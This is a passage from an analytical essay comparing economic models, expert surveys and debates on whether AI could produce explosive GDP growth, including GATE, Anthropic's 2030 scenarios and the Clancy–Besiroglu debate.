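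For both rates of improvement, the simulation includes the intermediate case and two others, one in which machines eventually do every task and one in which people keep 3 percent of tasks forever. In the private-business run, growth eventually explodes if machines do every task and falls towards 0.5 percent if people keep 3 percent of them, but the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

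This is because the futures differ only in what happens to the last few percent of tasks, and the economy takes a long time to get there. People still did 19 percent of tasks in 2023, by ChatGPT's count. If machines take over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the human share falls to 3 percent after 108 years, or somewhat sooner if automation speeds up. At the 4.2 percent rate measured in the computer industry, that takes 44 years. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth statistics therefore won't help us tell whether full automation is coming. Evidence on which tasks machines can do would be more informative.

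### Would AI change the parameters?

Coey thinks nothing in the model is specific to AI, because a growth economist ten years ago would have recognised all its parts. The objections respond to the January version and concern what the historical calibration leaves out.

AI may change parameters that the model treats as permanent. If AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work, past ideas become more useful and φ rises. If it helps them choose better experiments, λ may rise too. Raising φ from −2 to −1.85 would push Φ past 1 in the private-business run, though an economy that close to the threshold would still take centuries to explode. To match the Φ of the computer run, φ would have to reach about −0.4, so ideas would have to become far easier to build on than they have been. λ has less room to rise, because a value of 1 already means that researchers never duplicate each other's work.

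Coey's point that researchers would concentrate on the bottlenecks seems stronger, since the model has only a single stock of ideas. Because that stock doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, the model also can't represent AI that improves itself.

Adding digital workers to Jones and Tonetti's model as a separate category would change the results only if digital workers can do tasks that ordinary machines do badly. Jones and Tonetti would already count a digital worker as a machine, and machines in their model can multiply as fast as the economy builds them. The disagreement is therefore about how quickly machine ability falls off along the list of tasks. The model's estimate of this comes from data for 1950 to 2023, but Coey thinks the last three to five years contain new information that a calibration over decades misses.

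The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disagrees with a later version of the paper, which uses an even lower σ of 0.2. The post's author expects robots to do general physical work about as well as people by around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The post argues that once people are no longer the weak links, the elasticity between human and automated tasks stops mattering, and growth is limited by other things, such as energy.

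That follows from the model, so the argument depends on its assumption about robots. The post bases this assumption mainly on the rapid growth in the length of computer tasks that AI can complete, and extends the trend to physical work. The extension is a guess, but the historical data can't refute it because the industry series end between 2017 and 2023.

### GATE and the missing 25 trillion dollars

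Epoch AI's *GATE* starts from computing power instead of past automation. Investment pays for chips and for research into better chips and algorithms, which increases both the share of tasks AI can do and the amount of AI labour available to do them. The model calculates how much investment would be worthwhile, given the later consumption that automation makes possible. It sets the substitution parameter ρ between tasks at −0.65 (σ = 0.61) and holds TFP fixed.

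Potlogea and Ho (2025), who worked on the model, report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that its simulated growth can exceed 20 percent a year by the time AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. In the model, growth above 30 percent requires AI to automate between 50 and 70 percent of tasks. Under the default settings, growth is already 23 percent in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely.

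Partial automation can raise growth this much in *GATE*, even though tasks are complements, because AI keeps taking over more tasks as computing expands. By the weak-links formula, unlimited output in tasks that earn 30 percent of income would raise total output by at most 73 percent at σ = 0.61, before any displaced workers moved to other tasks. An economy growing at 20 percent a year would reach that limit in three years. The result therefore depends as much on the speed of automation as on its extent, and an economy that took thirty years to automate the same tasks would grow far more slowly.

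Potlogea and Ho also added three settings meant to slow growth in the model. In the first, AI developers capture only part of the value of their research. In the second, investors see an even chance that AI will never be able to automate more than 30 percent of tasks. The third stops displaced workers from moving to other tasks. With all three switched on, growth is still 12 percent when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

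The investment figures are much easier to check. *GATE*'s best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital that year. The model's figure is 66 times as large, though others also invested and not all of the five companies' spending was for AI. The five were forecast to roughly double their spending in 2026, and would have to keep doubling it every year until about 2031 to reach $25 trillion.

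Potlogea and Ho attribute the $25 trillion to the potential gains from full automation. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of it, so bringing full automation forward even slightly is very valuable. They are less sure why real investors invest so much less. Limiting how much value developers capture barely changes the model's initial investment. Adding investor uncertainty reduces it to 15 percent of world output, which is still about 40 times what the five companies spent.

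Their other possible explanations are fear of regulation or special taxes, uncertainty about the cost of automating physical work, and habits of mind such as assuming the future will resemble the past. They also acknowledge that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. On balance, they take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

That conclusion relies heavily on *GATE*, whose investment prediction was wrong. Their list of explanations omits the possibility that $25 trillion could not have bought the chips, because nobody had built the factories to make them. *GATE* does include costs for expanding quickly, but they are evidently too low if the model would put a quarter of world output into AI in its first year. Its growth rates depend on the computing power this investment buys, so its dates for fast growth are unreliable too. The claim about growth at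 30 percent automation doesn't depend on a date, so the error weakens it less, but it still assumes that enough chips exist by then to do the automated work quickly and in large amounts.

Wachter and Wachter instead start from the observed jump in investment and ask how large a productivity boom would justify it. They argue that a model should match this jump because the firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow accordingly. Since the method takes investment as given, it can't produce a surprise like the $25 trillion figure, but its estimate of the boom reflects investors' beliefs, which may be wrong.

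Potlogea and Ho defend their results by pointing out that critics attack the model from both sides. Sceptics object that it leaves out market power, robotics and the slow spread of technology, while some AI researchers object that it leaves out TFP growth and the possibility that AI software rapidly improves itself. But having critics on both sides doesn't mean that the errors cancel out. Potlogea and Ho also left the three brakes off by default because they worried about forcing the model towards a result they wanted. That worry is fair, but after the miss on investment, the slower settings are a better starting point.

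### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues published their model in September 2026 as a working paper of the Anthropic Institute. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject because it develops the Claude models. The authors state that the views are their own and acknowledge Claude's help with research and writing. Charles Jones is a co-author, so agreement with Jones and Tonetti's results is not independent confirmation.

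In this model, AI can do only cognitive work, which occupies 62 percent of American workers. Robots don't improve and people still do the physical tasks, which is largely why the scenarios stop at 2030.

Calibration determines only where the scenarios start. Records of how people use Claude at work suggest that AI could affect 14 percent of the economy's labour tasks in mid-2026. Korinek and colleagues, guided by a Census Bureau survey of firms, assume that people use it for a tenth of that work, so AI is used in about 1.4 percent of all labour tasks. Their values for 2030 are assumptions with no probabilities attached.

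| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions for 2030* | | | |
| Labour tasks done with AI | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |
| Cost saving on each | 26 percent | 36 percent | 55 percent |
| Share of these that AI does alone | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| *Results for 2030* | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | up 1.6 percent | up 8.3 percent | up 32 percent |
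| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| Labour's share of income | 59 percent | 56 percent | 45 percent |
| Unemployment | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |

Much of the GDP gain in the extreme scenario comes from more capital rather than higher productivity. TFP is 13 percent higher than without AI, while the capital stock is 56 percent larger. Unemployment reduces the GDP gain. If cognitive workers' wages fell fast enough to keep them employed, GDP would be 37 percent higher instead of 32 percent, but those wages would end up 42 percent lower than without AI.

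Growth of 15 percent a year can't last indefinitely in this economy, because physical work would eventually limit it. If cognitive work became free and everyone who used to do it moved to the remaining jobs, the CES formula with the model's σ of 0.5 implies that today's capital stock would produce about twice today's output. If the economy kept adding capital until the return was back to normal, output would be about seven times today's. A sevenfold rise takes around 13 years at 15.4 percent a year, so this level effect could look like permanently faster growth for more than a decade.

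Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. They ran the model separately for each person who answered all the questions, and the median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher by 2030, close to the substantial scenario. Because the model only converts the answers into economic terms, this result is some evidence of what the public expects but doesn't test the model.

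### Why research adds so little by 2030

In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that research gets a share of GDP that doesn't depend on AI, so if AI raises GDP by 32 percent, it also raises research effort by 32 percent. Growth in the stock of ideas then rises from 1.67 to 2.02 percent a year. That increase is small and comes mostly near the end of the period, so it adds little to the stock by 2030. With the exponent of 0.35, even a permanent 32 percent rise in research effort would eventually add only about 10 percent to the stock of ideas.

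The small effect therefore comes mostly from the set-up. In this model, AI never doubles the number of researchers, let alone multiplies it by 100. New ideas don't improve AI either, because the modellers fix the improvement in AI in advance. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the web page that presents the scenarios, describes the extreme one as likely to require AI systems that improve themselves. AI's effect on AI research may be very large in that scenario, but it is implicit in the assumed improvement in AI and doesn't appear as a result of research.

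More than one outside economist who read a draft argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could accelerate technological progress, and Anthropic lists this criticism as unresolved. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

Davidson and colleagues, including Anton Korinek, got their six-year singularity by letting better software speed up research, a link that the Anthropic model leaves out. The results differ because the models contain different feedback loops, not because the economists have different temperaments, since Korinek worked on both.

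### Comparing the assumptions

| | Jones and Tonetti | *GATE* | Korinek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI can automate | Any task, following the historical pattern | Any task, as computing grows | Cognitive tasks only |
| What sets the pace | Past automation, as judged by ChatGPT | Investment that the model chooses | Assumptions about 2030 |
| Elasticity between tasks | 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
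| Investment | 20 percent of output | 24 percent of world output for AI alone in 2025 | Responds to the return on capital |
| Effect of research | Improves machines and people | Improves AI; TFP stays fixed | Adds slowly to the stock of ideas |
| Growth | 2.2 or 9.6 percent in 2040 | 23 percent in 2027 | 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 percent in 2030 |

Most of the difference in growth comes from the pace of automation, which can be compared across models as the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Jones and Tonetti use 1.7 percent for private business and 4.2 percent for computers. The Anthropic scenarios average about 0.4, 2.4 and 8.6 percent between mid-2026 and 2030, excluding new tasks for people. The extreme scenario automates work about five times as fast as American business has since 1950, and twice as fast as the computer industry has.

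The fast models give fairly similar growth rates when the extent of automation is similar. In the extreme Anthropic scenario, AI takes part in 30 percent of labour tasks and growth is 15 percent, while *GATE* has growth above 20 percent when AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. The match is partly a coincidence of definitions, because "30 percent of tasks" can't be compared across models without knowing which tasks each model includes. Jones and Tonetti, for example, would describe today's economy as 81 percent automated, because their list includes everything that machines have taken over since well before 1950.

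The models also differ in how much a firm saves when it automates a task. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines improve gradually and firms switch when a machine costs the same as a person, so the switch saves nothing at first and the benefits come later, as the machine improves. In the Anthropic scenarios, AI is between 26 and 55 percent cheaper from the start. This helps explain why growth reaches 5.4 percent in the substantial scenario, even though that scenario automates tasks more slowly than the computer run. Gradual switching fits most of the history of machinery, but a sudden saving is more realistic if a new AI model can do a job at a small fraction of its former cost on the day of its release.

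The elasticity between tasks matters, but less than its prominence in the debate suggests. In the earlier example of unlimited work in tasks that earn a third of income, replacing Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3 with the 0.61 in GATE raises the gain in output from 19 to 87 percent. That difference is large for an economy in which a third of the work is automated, but it can't by itself turn 2 percent growth into 20.

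None of the three models starts from a hundredfold or thousandfold increase in the workforce. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the human workforce grows by 1 percent a year and AI counts as capital. Multiplying their labour term by 100 would represent adding workers who can do every task that people do now, which is not how they think of AI.

The Anthropic model represents AI as a lower cost on some tasks, and the number of workers this replaces has to be worked out from the results. In the extreme scenario, the model's demand formula implies that the tasks AI does alone amount to what roughly half of today's workforce could do. This raises effective labour by about half, which is already enough for 15 percent growth and 12 percent unemployment.

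*GATE* comes closest to simulating a multiplied labour force, because it combines people and AI in a workforce that grows with chip production, chip performance and better algorithms. But the size of that workforce depends on investment, which is calculated within the model, so a user can't simply set it to 100 or 1,000 times today's level. Potlogea and Ho report growth by the share of tasks automated, but don't state how many AI workers do those tasks.

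## Expert forecasts, and the dispute over trusting models outside their range

Forecasters can allow for things that the simulations leave out, such as licensing rules or parents who prefer a human teacher. But a forecast doesn't come with a list of its assumptions, so it is harder to find out why one went wrong.

### What economists and other groups expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed four groups between October 2025 and February 2026: 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests) and 401 members of the public. The questions were about the United States and took about eight hours to answer.

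Respondents considered three levels that AI might reach by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all of the five-day jobs, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a person can drive. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, research that used to take years takes months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. The rapid scenario comes close to the premise of a hundredfold workforce because firms could buy most kinds of labour for no more than they pay now.

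The table gives each group's median forecast of yearly GDP growth, first all things considered and then assuming AI advances rapidly. The last column shows the range from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI | Range for 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 percent | 3.3 percent | 2.5 percent | 3.5 percent | 1.0 to 7.0 percent |
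| AI specialists | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 3.0 percent | 5.3 percent | 2.3 to 9.3 percent |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 2.5 percent | 4.0 percent | 1.0 to 7.0 percent |
| Public | 2.4 percent | 3.5 percent | 2.8 percent | 4.5 percent | 2.5 to 7.1 percent |

The economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 14 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the slow one 39 percent. For 2025–2029, they forecast growth of 3.3, 2.6 and 2.0 percent in these scenarios, respectively. The probability-weighted average is 2.5 percent, the same as their overall forecast, so their answers are at least consistent with each other.

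The economists expect strikingly little growth from such capable AI. In their rapid scenario, American GDP in 2050 is 25 percent larger than in their overall forecast. That is not much more than the 19 percent that the weak-links formula gives for unlimited cognitive work at σ = 0.3, even though the rapid scenario also includes capable robots. The economists do expect AI to reduce labour's share of income, from 55 to 45 percent by 2050.

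They most often cited slow adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little by 2030, but a weaker one for the late 2040s, when AI of this quality would have been available for about fifteen years or more.

Medians also don't show small chances of very fast growth. Someone who sees a 70 percent chance of 3 percent growth and a 30 percent chance of 30 percent growth will report a median of 3 percent. Karger and colleagues therefore also combined everyone's full range of answers. If AI advances rapidly, the economists' combined forecast gives a 10 percent chance of growth above 8.4 percent a year in the late 2040s. Since they give rapid AI a 14 percent chance, that scenario adds only about 1.4 percentage points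 to their overall probability of such growth. The AI specialists' combined forecast gives at least a 10 percent chance of growth of 10 percent or more if AI advances rapidly.

### What a survey can show about a future nobody has seen

A survey can show where forecasters disagree, even if it can't settle who is right. Karger and colleagues broke down the variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about how fast AI will advance accounted for 0.3 percent, disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect growth accounted for 16 percent, and nearly all the rest was each person's own uncertainty. Two economists who both chose "rapid" may have pictured different AI systems, which would make some disagreement about AI look like disagreement about economics. But a separate panel surveyed in February 2026 made nearly the same economic forecasts even though it gave rapid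 progress a higher probability.

The survey is weaker evidence about what growth would actually be. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions, and nobody has a record of forecasting economies in which machines surpass people at most work. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 finished, and only two of the 69 economists came from the group chosen for being well known. The researchers also displayed past growth prominently beside the questions, which they suggest may have anchored the answers. The public's forecast of 3.5 percent for 2025–2029 is very close to the economists' 3.3 percent, either because training in economics makes little difference to this question or because both groups started from the same graph of past growth.

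More discussion might not resolve the disagreement. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), whose author was the sceptic in the magazine's 2023 debate, describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. The superforecasters' median was initially 5 percent and the AI experts' was 25 percent. The organisers rewarded clear arguments and accurate predictions of the other group's answers. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent and the AI experts' had not changed. In a follow-up study, 22 people who disagreed about AI each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's case to its satisfaction, and their forecasts still didn't converge.

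The author concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak, so people reasonably keep the beliefs they started with. If that is right, a survey's median mostly reflects how many people from each side the organisers invited.

### Being wrong about AI and right about GDP

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts about AI itself with eighteen months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts somewhat less, and only company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054.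 By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. The largest miss was on a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

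The economists' answers to Karger and colleagues show roughly how much an error about AI progress matters for GDP. If the economists had been certain of rapid AI progress, their growth forecast would have risen from 2.5 to 3.3 percent for this decade and to 3.5 percent for the late 2040s. Correcting the whole error would therefore add no more than a percentage point. For growth to reach 10 percent, they would also have to be wrong about how AI turns into output, which test scores don't measure.

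Other results that Todd reports are more relevant, because they concern adoption. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7 percent. These misses are modest, and $100 billion is only about 0.3 percent of American GDP, but the misses count against the economists' main reason for expecting slow growth.

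Most forecasters have so far been right about GDP itself. They expected AI to have no large effect on it yet, as did Todd, and it has had none. In late November 2026, Wolfers (2026) wrote in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt* that AI's productivity boom had yet to arrive. *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, also from November, argues that the AI industry correctly predicted how fast AI would improve but not how much it would change the world, and asks where the growth is.

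A short calculation suggests that AI should have added hardly any growth so far. Korinek and colleagues assumed that people used AI for about 1.4 percent of labour tasks in mid-2026. If AI cut the cost of each task by 26 percent, or 0.30 in logarithms, it would raise total factor productivity by 0.6 × 0.014 × 0.30, or about a quarter of a percent, which is too small to pick out in the national accounts. Forecasters who expect an explosion in the 2030s and those who expect none would both have predicted this, so it is weak evidence for either view.

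A forecaster can expect low growth and still believe AI will become very powerful. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects growth of about 5 percent a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone.

### Clancy and Besiroglu

In 2023, Clancy and Besiroglu debated whether AI that can do most or all of what people do would cause explosive growth. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate, or about 20 percent a year, for at least a decade. Given such AI, Besiroglu put the chance of an explosion at 65 percent. Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent, with most of that probability on growth near the lower edge of the definition. Besiroglu also gave an 80 percent chance that such AI would arrive this century, which makes his overall probability of an explosion about 52 percent.

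Clancy's central argument is that economists leave things out of a model when including them would not change the answer, but they can judge that only for the conditions they have in mind. For example, leaving waiting time out of the idea production function does little harm while research effort grows by about 5 percent a year, but it led to the implausible jump to 167 percent growth in ideas when effort rose a hundredfold.

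Clancy offers a small model to explain why past automation didn't speed up growth. In the model, invention consists of many tasks, all of them necessary. Each year machines take over 1 percent of the tasks still done by people, and the freed workers move to the rest, so each remaining task gets 1 percent more labour. But each task also needs 1 percent more labour every year, because ideas get harder to find. The two effects cancel, and growth stays at 2 percent.

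Changing one number in this model changes the result. If machines take over 5 percent of the remaining tasks a year, and ideas get harder to find with each advance rather than with each passing year, labour per task grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. Growth then speeds up until the difficulty rises just as fast, at which point growth is 10 percent a year. Growth takes about 28 years to reach even 5 percent. Clancy accepts that much faster automation, or automation of every task, would break this pattern, but he doubts either will happen because of what he calls "a billion little bottlenecks".

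Besides the materials and waiting times described earlier, his list includes jobs whose methods nobody has written down, which an AI might have to learn at the pace of a human apprentice. Customers may insist on live musicians and human judges. Doctors, lawyers and plumbers need licences, and in many places only a dealer may sell a car. Some uses of extra intelligence would also offset each other, as when two rival advertisers both buy more of it.

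Besiroglu replied that growth had already accelerated twice, after the invention of farming and during the Industrial Revolution, and that several East Asian economies had grown at double-digit rates while catching up. Clancy accepted this but noted that none of these cases was caused by a sudden influx of intelligence. Besiroglu also argued that earlier machines each automated a small piece of production and required expensive changes around them, whereas an AI that can do everything a person can would fit into existing jobs. He thought bottlenecks would matter only if they covered roughly a quarter of all tasks, and that even then automation could raise output 10 to 100 times.

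The CES formula supports only the lower end of that claim. Suppose people do every task at first, then machines take over three-quarters of the tasks and do them without limit, while everyone moves to the remaining quarter. Output would rise 16-fold at σ = 0.5 and 7-fold at σ = 0.3. A 16-fold rise over 15 years is growth of 20 percent a year, but over 30 years it is less than 10 percent.

Clancy's bottlenecks could prevent an explosion and still allow fast growth. Suppose they hold a quarter of the economy to 2 percent growth a year while the rest grows by 30 percent, with σ = 0.5 between the two and no workers changing jobs. Total growth falls from 22 percent in the first year to 8 percent in the tenth, because spending shifts towards the slow part. The economy fails the test of 20 percent annual growth for a decade, but it still grows by an average of 14 percent a year and ends nearly four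 times as large. Clancy would be right by the definition both debaters used, but most economists would have badly underestimated growth.

Besiroglu concluded that putting the probability of explosive growth anywhere between 25 and 75 percent was reasonable, partly because nobody had produced a devastating counterargument. That is a weak reason, because several small obstacles can together make explosive growth unlikely. If ten independent obstacles each had a 10 percent chance of preventing it, the chance of explosive growth would be 35 percent. In practice the obstacles are not independent. An AI that learned undocumented jobs quickly would probably also find substitutes for scarce materials, so the chance of overcoming every obstacle is higher than multiplying the separate chances would give.

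### Five assumptions and a bet

Moll and Imas make a narrower claim, about the next 10 to 15 years. They accept that AI's abilities are growing extremely fast and that textbook growth theory allows double-digit growth. But they argue that such growth would require five things at once: fast automation across the economy, continued high spending on what AI automates, buyers and investment for the output, explosive technological progress from automated research, and no destruction of economic value by AI-driven cyberattacks.

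Moll and Imas call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely and regard 4 to 5 percent as a much more reasonable baseline, though they say that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast. Their baseline is higher than the median economist in the survey expects even if AI advances rapidly, so they are sceptics only by comparison with people in the AI industry.

The chance that all five conditions hold depends on how they are related. If each had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 17 percent. But firms that see fast automation are also more likely to invest, so the combined chance would be higher. The list may also be stricter than it needs to be. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15 percent in 2030 even though AI does only cognitive work and the stock of ideas ends up just 0.6 percent larger.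 However, that scenario assumes rapid improvement in AI, which may itself require automated research. It also covers only a few years, and the case against 10 percent growth lasting for a decade or more is stronger.

Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and Andrew Ho pay a total of $240,000 if American GDP per person rises by at least 15 percent within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. If it doesn't, William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen pay them $60,000. The rise is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The population figure includes only humans.

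At these odds, the two sides break even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. But money would be worth less to people in a much richer economy, so we can't infer from the bet that Moll's estimate is below 20 percent and MacAskill's above it. If a dollar were worth half as much to them after such a boom, the break-even point would be 33 percent, and Moll could accept the bet while believing in a 30 percent chance. The bet is also an imperfect test of the article's claim, because Moll would win if growth ran at 12 percent for five years, a rate in the range that the article calls extremely unlikely.

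### People who expect 10 percent or more

According to Moll and Imas, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has said that AI could raise growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks 30 percent or more is possible within the decade. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, advises people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the advice. Moll and Imas read Douglas's advice as implying growth of 100 percent a year, but two doublings over the whole decade would require growth of only 15 percent a year.

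Their main reason is the feedback loop that Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed, in which output is spent on chips that run more AI workers. The computing power used to train AI had been doubling every six months when Besiroglu and Clancy debated.

These people also have a financial interest in AI. Amodei and Douglas work for Anthropic, which raises money on the promise of AI, Musk owns a competitor, and Aschenbrenner founded an investment fund that bets on the technology. That is a reason to discount their confidence, but Todd's scoring suggests doing so only moderately for their forecasts of AI's abilities. When company leaders promised something in six months, a forecast of six to eighteen months would have done well. Their growth forecasts have no comparable record, and Anthropic's own economists reach 15 percent growth only in the most extreme of their three scenarios.

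Moll and Imas also suspect that people in the industry see their own work transformed and wrongly assume that the rest of the economy will follow. Academic economists could make the opposite mistake. *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that an unnamed leading economist found it shocking that so few colleagues had even tried to speak with Anthropic or OpenAI. In the same article, the economist Tyler Cowen objects that a much-cited model by Daron Acemoglu finds small gains because it assumes that AI will not do new things. Economists have built careers on existing models, and 30 percent growth would make much of that work obsolete.

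### The Lucas critique applies to both sides

In the 1950s and 1960s, unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, and some economists concluded that governments could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the relation depended on inflation being unexpected. Workers had agreed to wages expecting stable prices, so when prices rose, hiring became more profitable. Once inflation stayed high, workers demanded wages that allowed for it, and in the 1970s many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together.

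The economist Robert Lucas pointed out in 1976 that a relation fitted to past data reflects the decisions people made under past conditions, and can shift when those conditions change. Economists call this the Lucas critique. His remedy was to build models from things that policy changes don't affect, mainly people's preferences and the available technology. This works less well for AI, which changes technology itself. A modeller who treats σ as a fixed fact about production can't be sure it will stay fixed.

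Forecasts of explosive growth rely on several figures measured under conditions that such growth could change. The exponent of 0.32, which links research effort to new ideas, comes from a time when researchers were expensive and firms funded only their more promising projects. If research became nearly free, firms would also fund worse projects, which could lower the return. But they might also take up good projects that used to need too many people, which could raise it. Similarly, households chose today's saving rates when they expected to become about 2 percent richer a year, and nobody knows what they would choose if they expected 20 percent.

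The forecast of steady 2 percent growth is a fitted relation too, and it depends on how fast research effort grows. Bloom and colleagues estimate that American research effort has doubled about every 13 years, or grown 5.3 percent a year. Multiplying by 0.32 gives 1.7 percent growth in ideas. If AI made research effort grow by 30 percent a year, the same relation would give 9.6 percent. If the supply of researchers stopped growing and AI didn't help, growth in ideas would eventually fall to zero. On this account, projecting 2 percent growth to 2100 assumes that research effort will keep growing at its past rate.

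Davidson argued in 2021 that past growth gives no good reason to dismiss explosive growth this century, even though income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900. Steady growth would also take the economy outside the range of past experience, but later. The historian Ian Morris, quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that another century of 3.5 percent growth would make the world economy about 30 times as large, and that the Earth doesn't have enough of the resources we now use to support that with present methods. The economy would take 134 years to grow a hundredfold at that rate.

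The critique weakens the forecast of explosive growth more than the forecast of continued 2 percent growth. The 2 percent trend has held through electrification, computers and two world wars, so it can't depend on many details of how people live and work. No model of explosive growth has passed a comparable test. But people remained necessary for most production throughout that period, so the record is only partial evidence about an economy in which AI can replace them.

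### Does doubt make an explosion unlikely?

Clancy moves from doubt about the models to a low probability of explosive growth. If the models fail, that probability needs another basis, usually the historical record, and the result depends on what one counts. Laplace's rule estimates a probability from a short record by dividing the number of successes plus one by the number of trials plus two. None of the twelve decades since 1900 brought explosive growth to the leading economies, so the rule gives 1 in 14, or 7 percent, for the next one. If one counts technologies instead, the rule gives 1 in 5, because electricity, modern chemistry and computers all failed to produce an explosion. Adding farming and the Industrial Revolution as successes raises this to 3 in 7, or 43 percent, though those accelerations took centuries and never came near 20 percent a year.

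Suppose the growth models, taken at face value, imply an 80 percent chance of an explosion once AI can do all human work. Someone who falls back on the 7 percent reaches 15 percent, the middle of Clancy's range, by giving the models a weight of only 11 percent. Someone who falls back on the 20 percent is at the top of that range without giving the models any weight. Clancy's figure therefore depends at least as much on which history one falls back on as on how much one doubts the models.

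For forecasts of the growth rate itself, more uncertainty means a wider range. Suppose the median is Moll and Imas's baseline of about 4.5 percent and the 90th percentile is 7 percent. If the logarithm of growth follows a bell curve, the chance of growth above 10 percent is 1 percent. Doubling the spread while keeping the median fixed moves the 90th percentile to about 11 percent and raises the chance of growth above 10 percent to 12 percent. It is therefore hard to hold both that the uncertainty is enormous and that growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely. For someone whose median is 30 percent, more uncertainty lowers the chance of growth above 10 percent.

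Clancy puts the chance of a decade averaging 20 percent annual growth at 10 to 20 percent. Such a decade requires automation to spread fast, capital to keep up and bottlenecks to give way for ten years without a long interruption, so Clancy has good reason to say that most scenarios don't produce one. But any decade that averages 20 percent growth includes at least one year above 15 percent, and in many scenarios growth exceeds 15 percent for a year without averaging 20 percent over a decade. A forecaster who accepts Clancy's estimate must therefore, assuming the same AI capabilities, put the chance of a single year above 15 percent at least that high, and probably a good deal higher.
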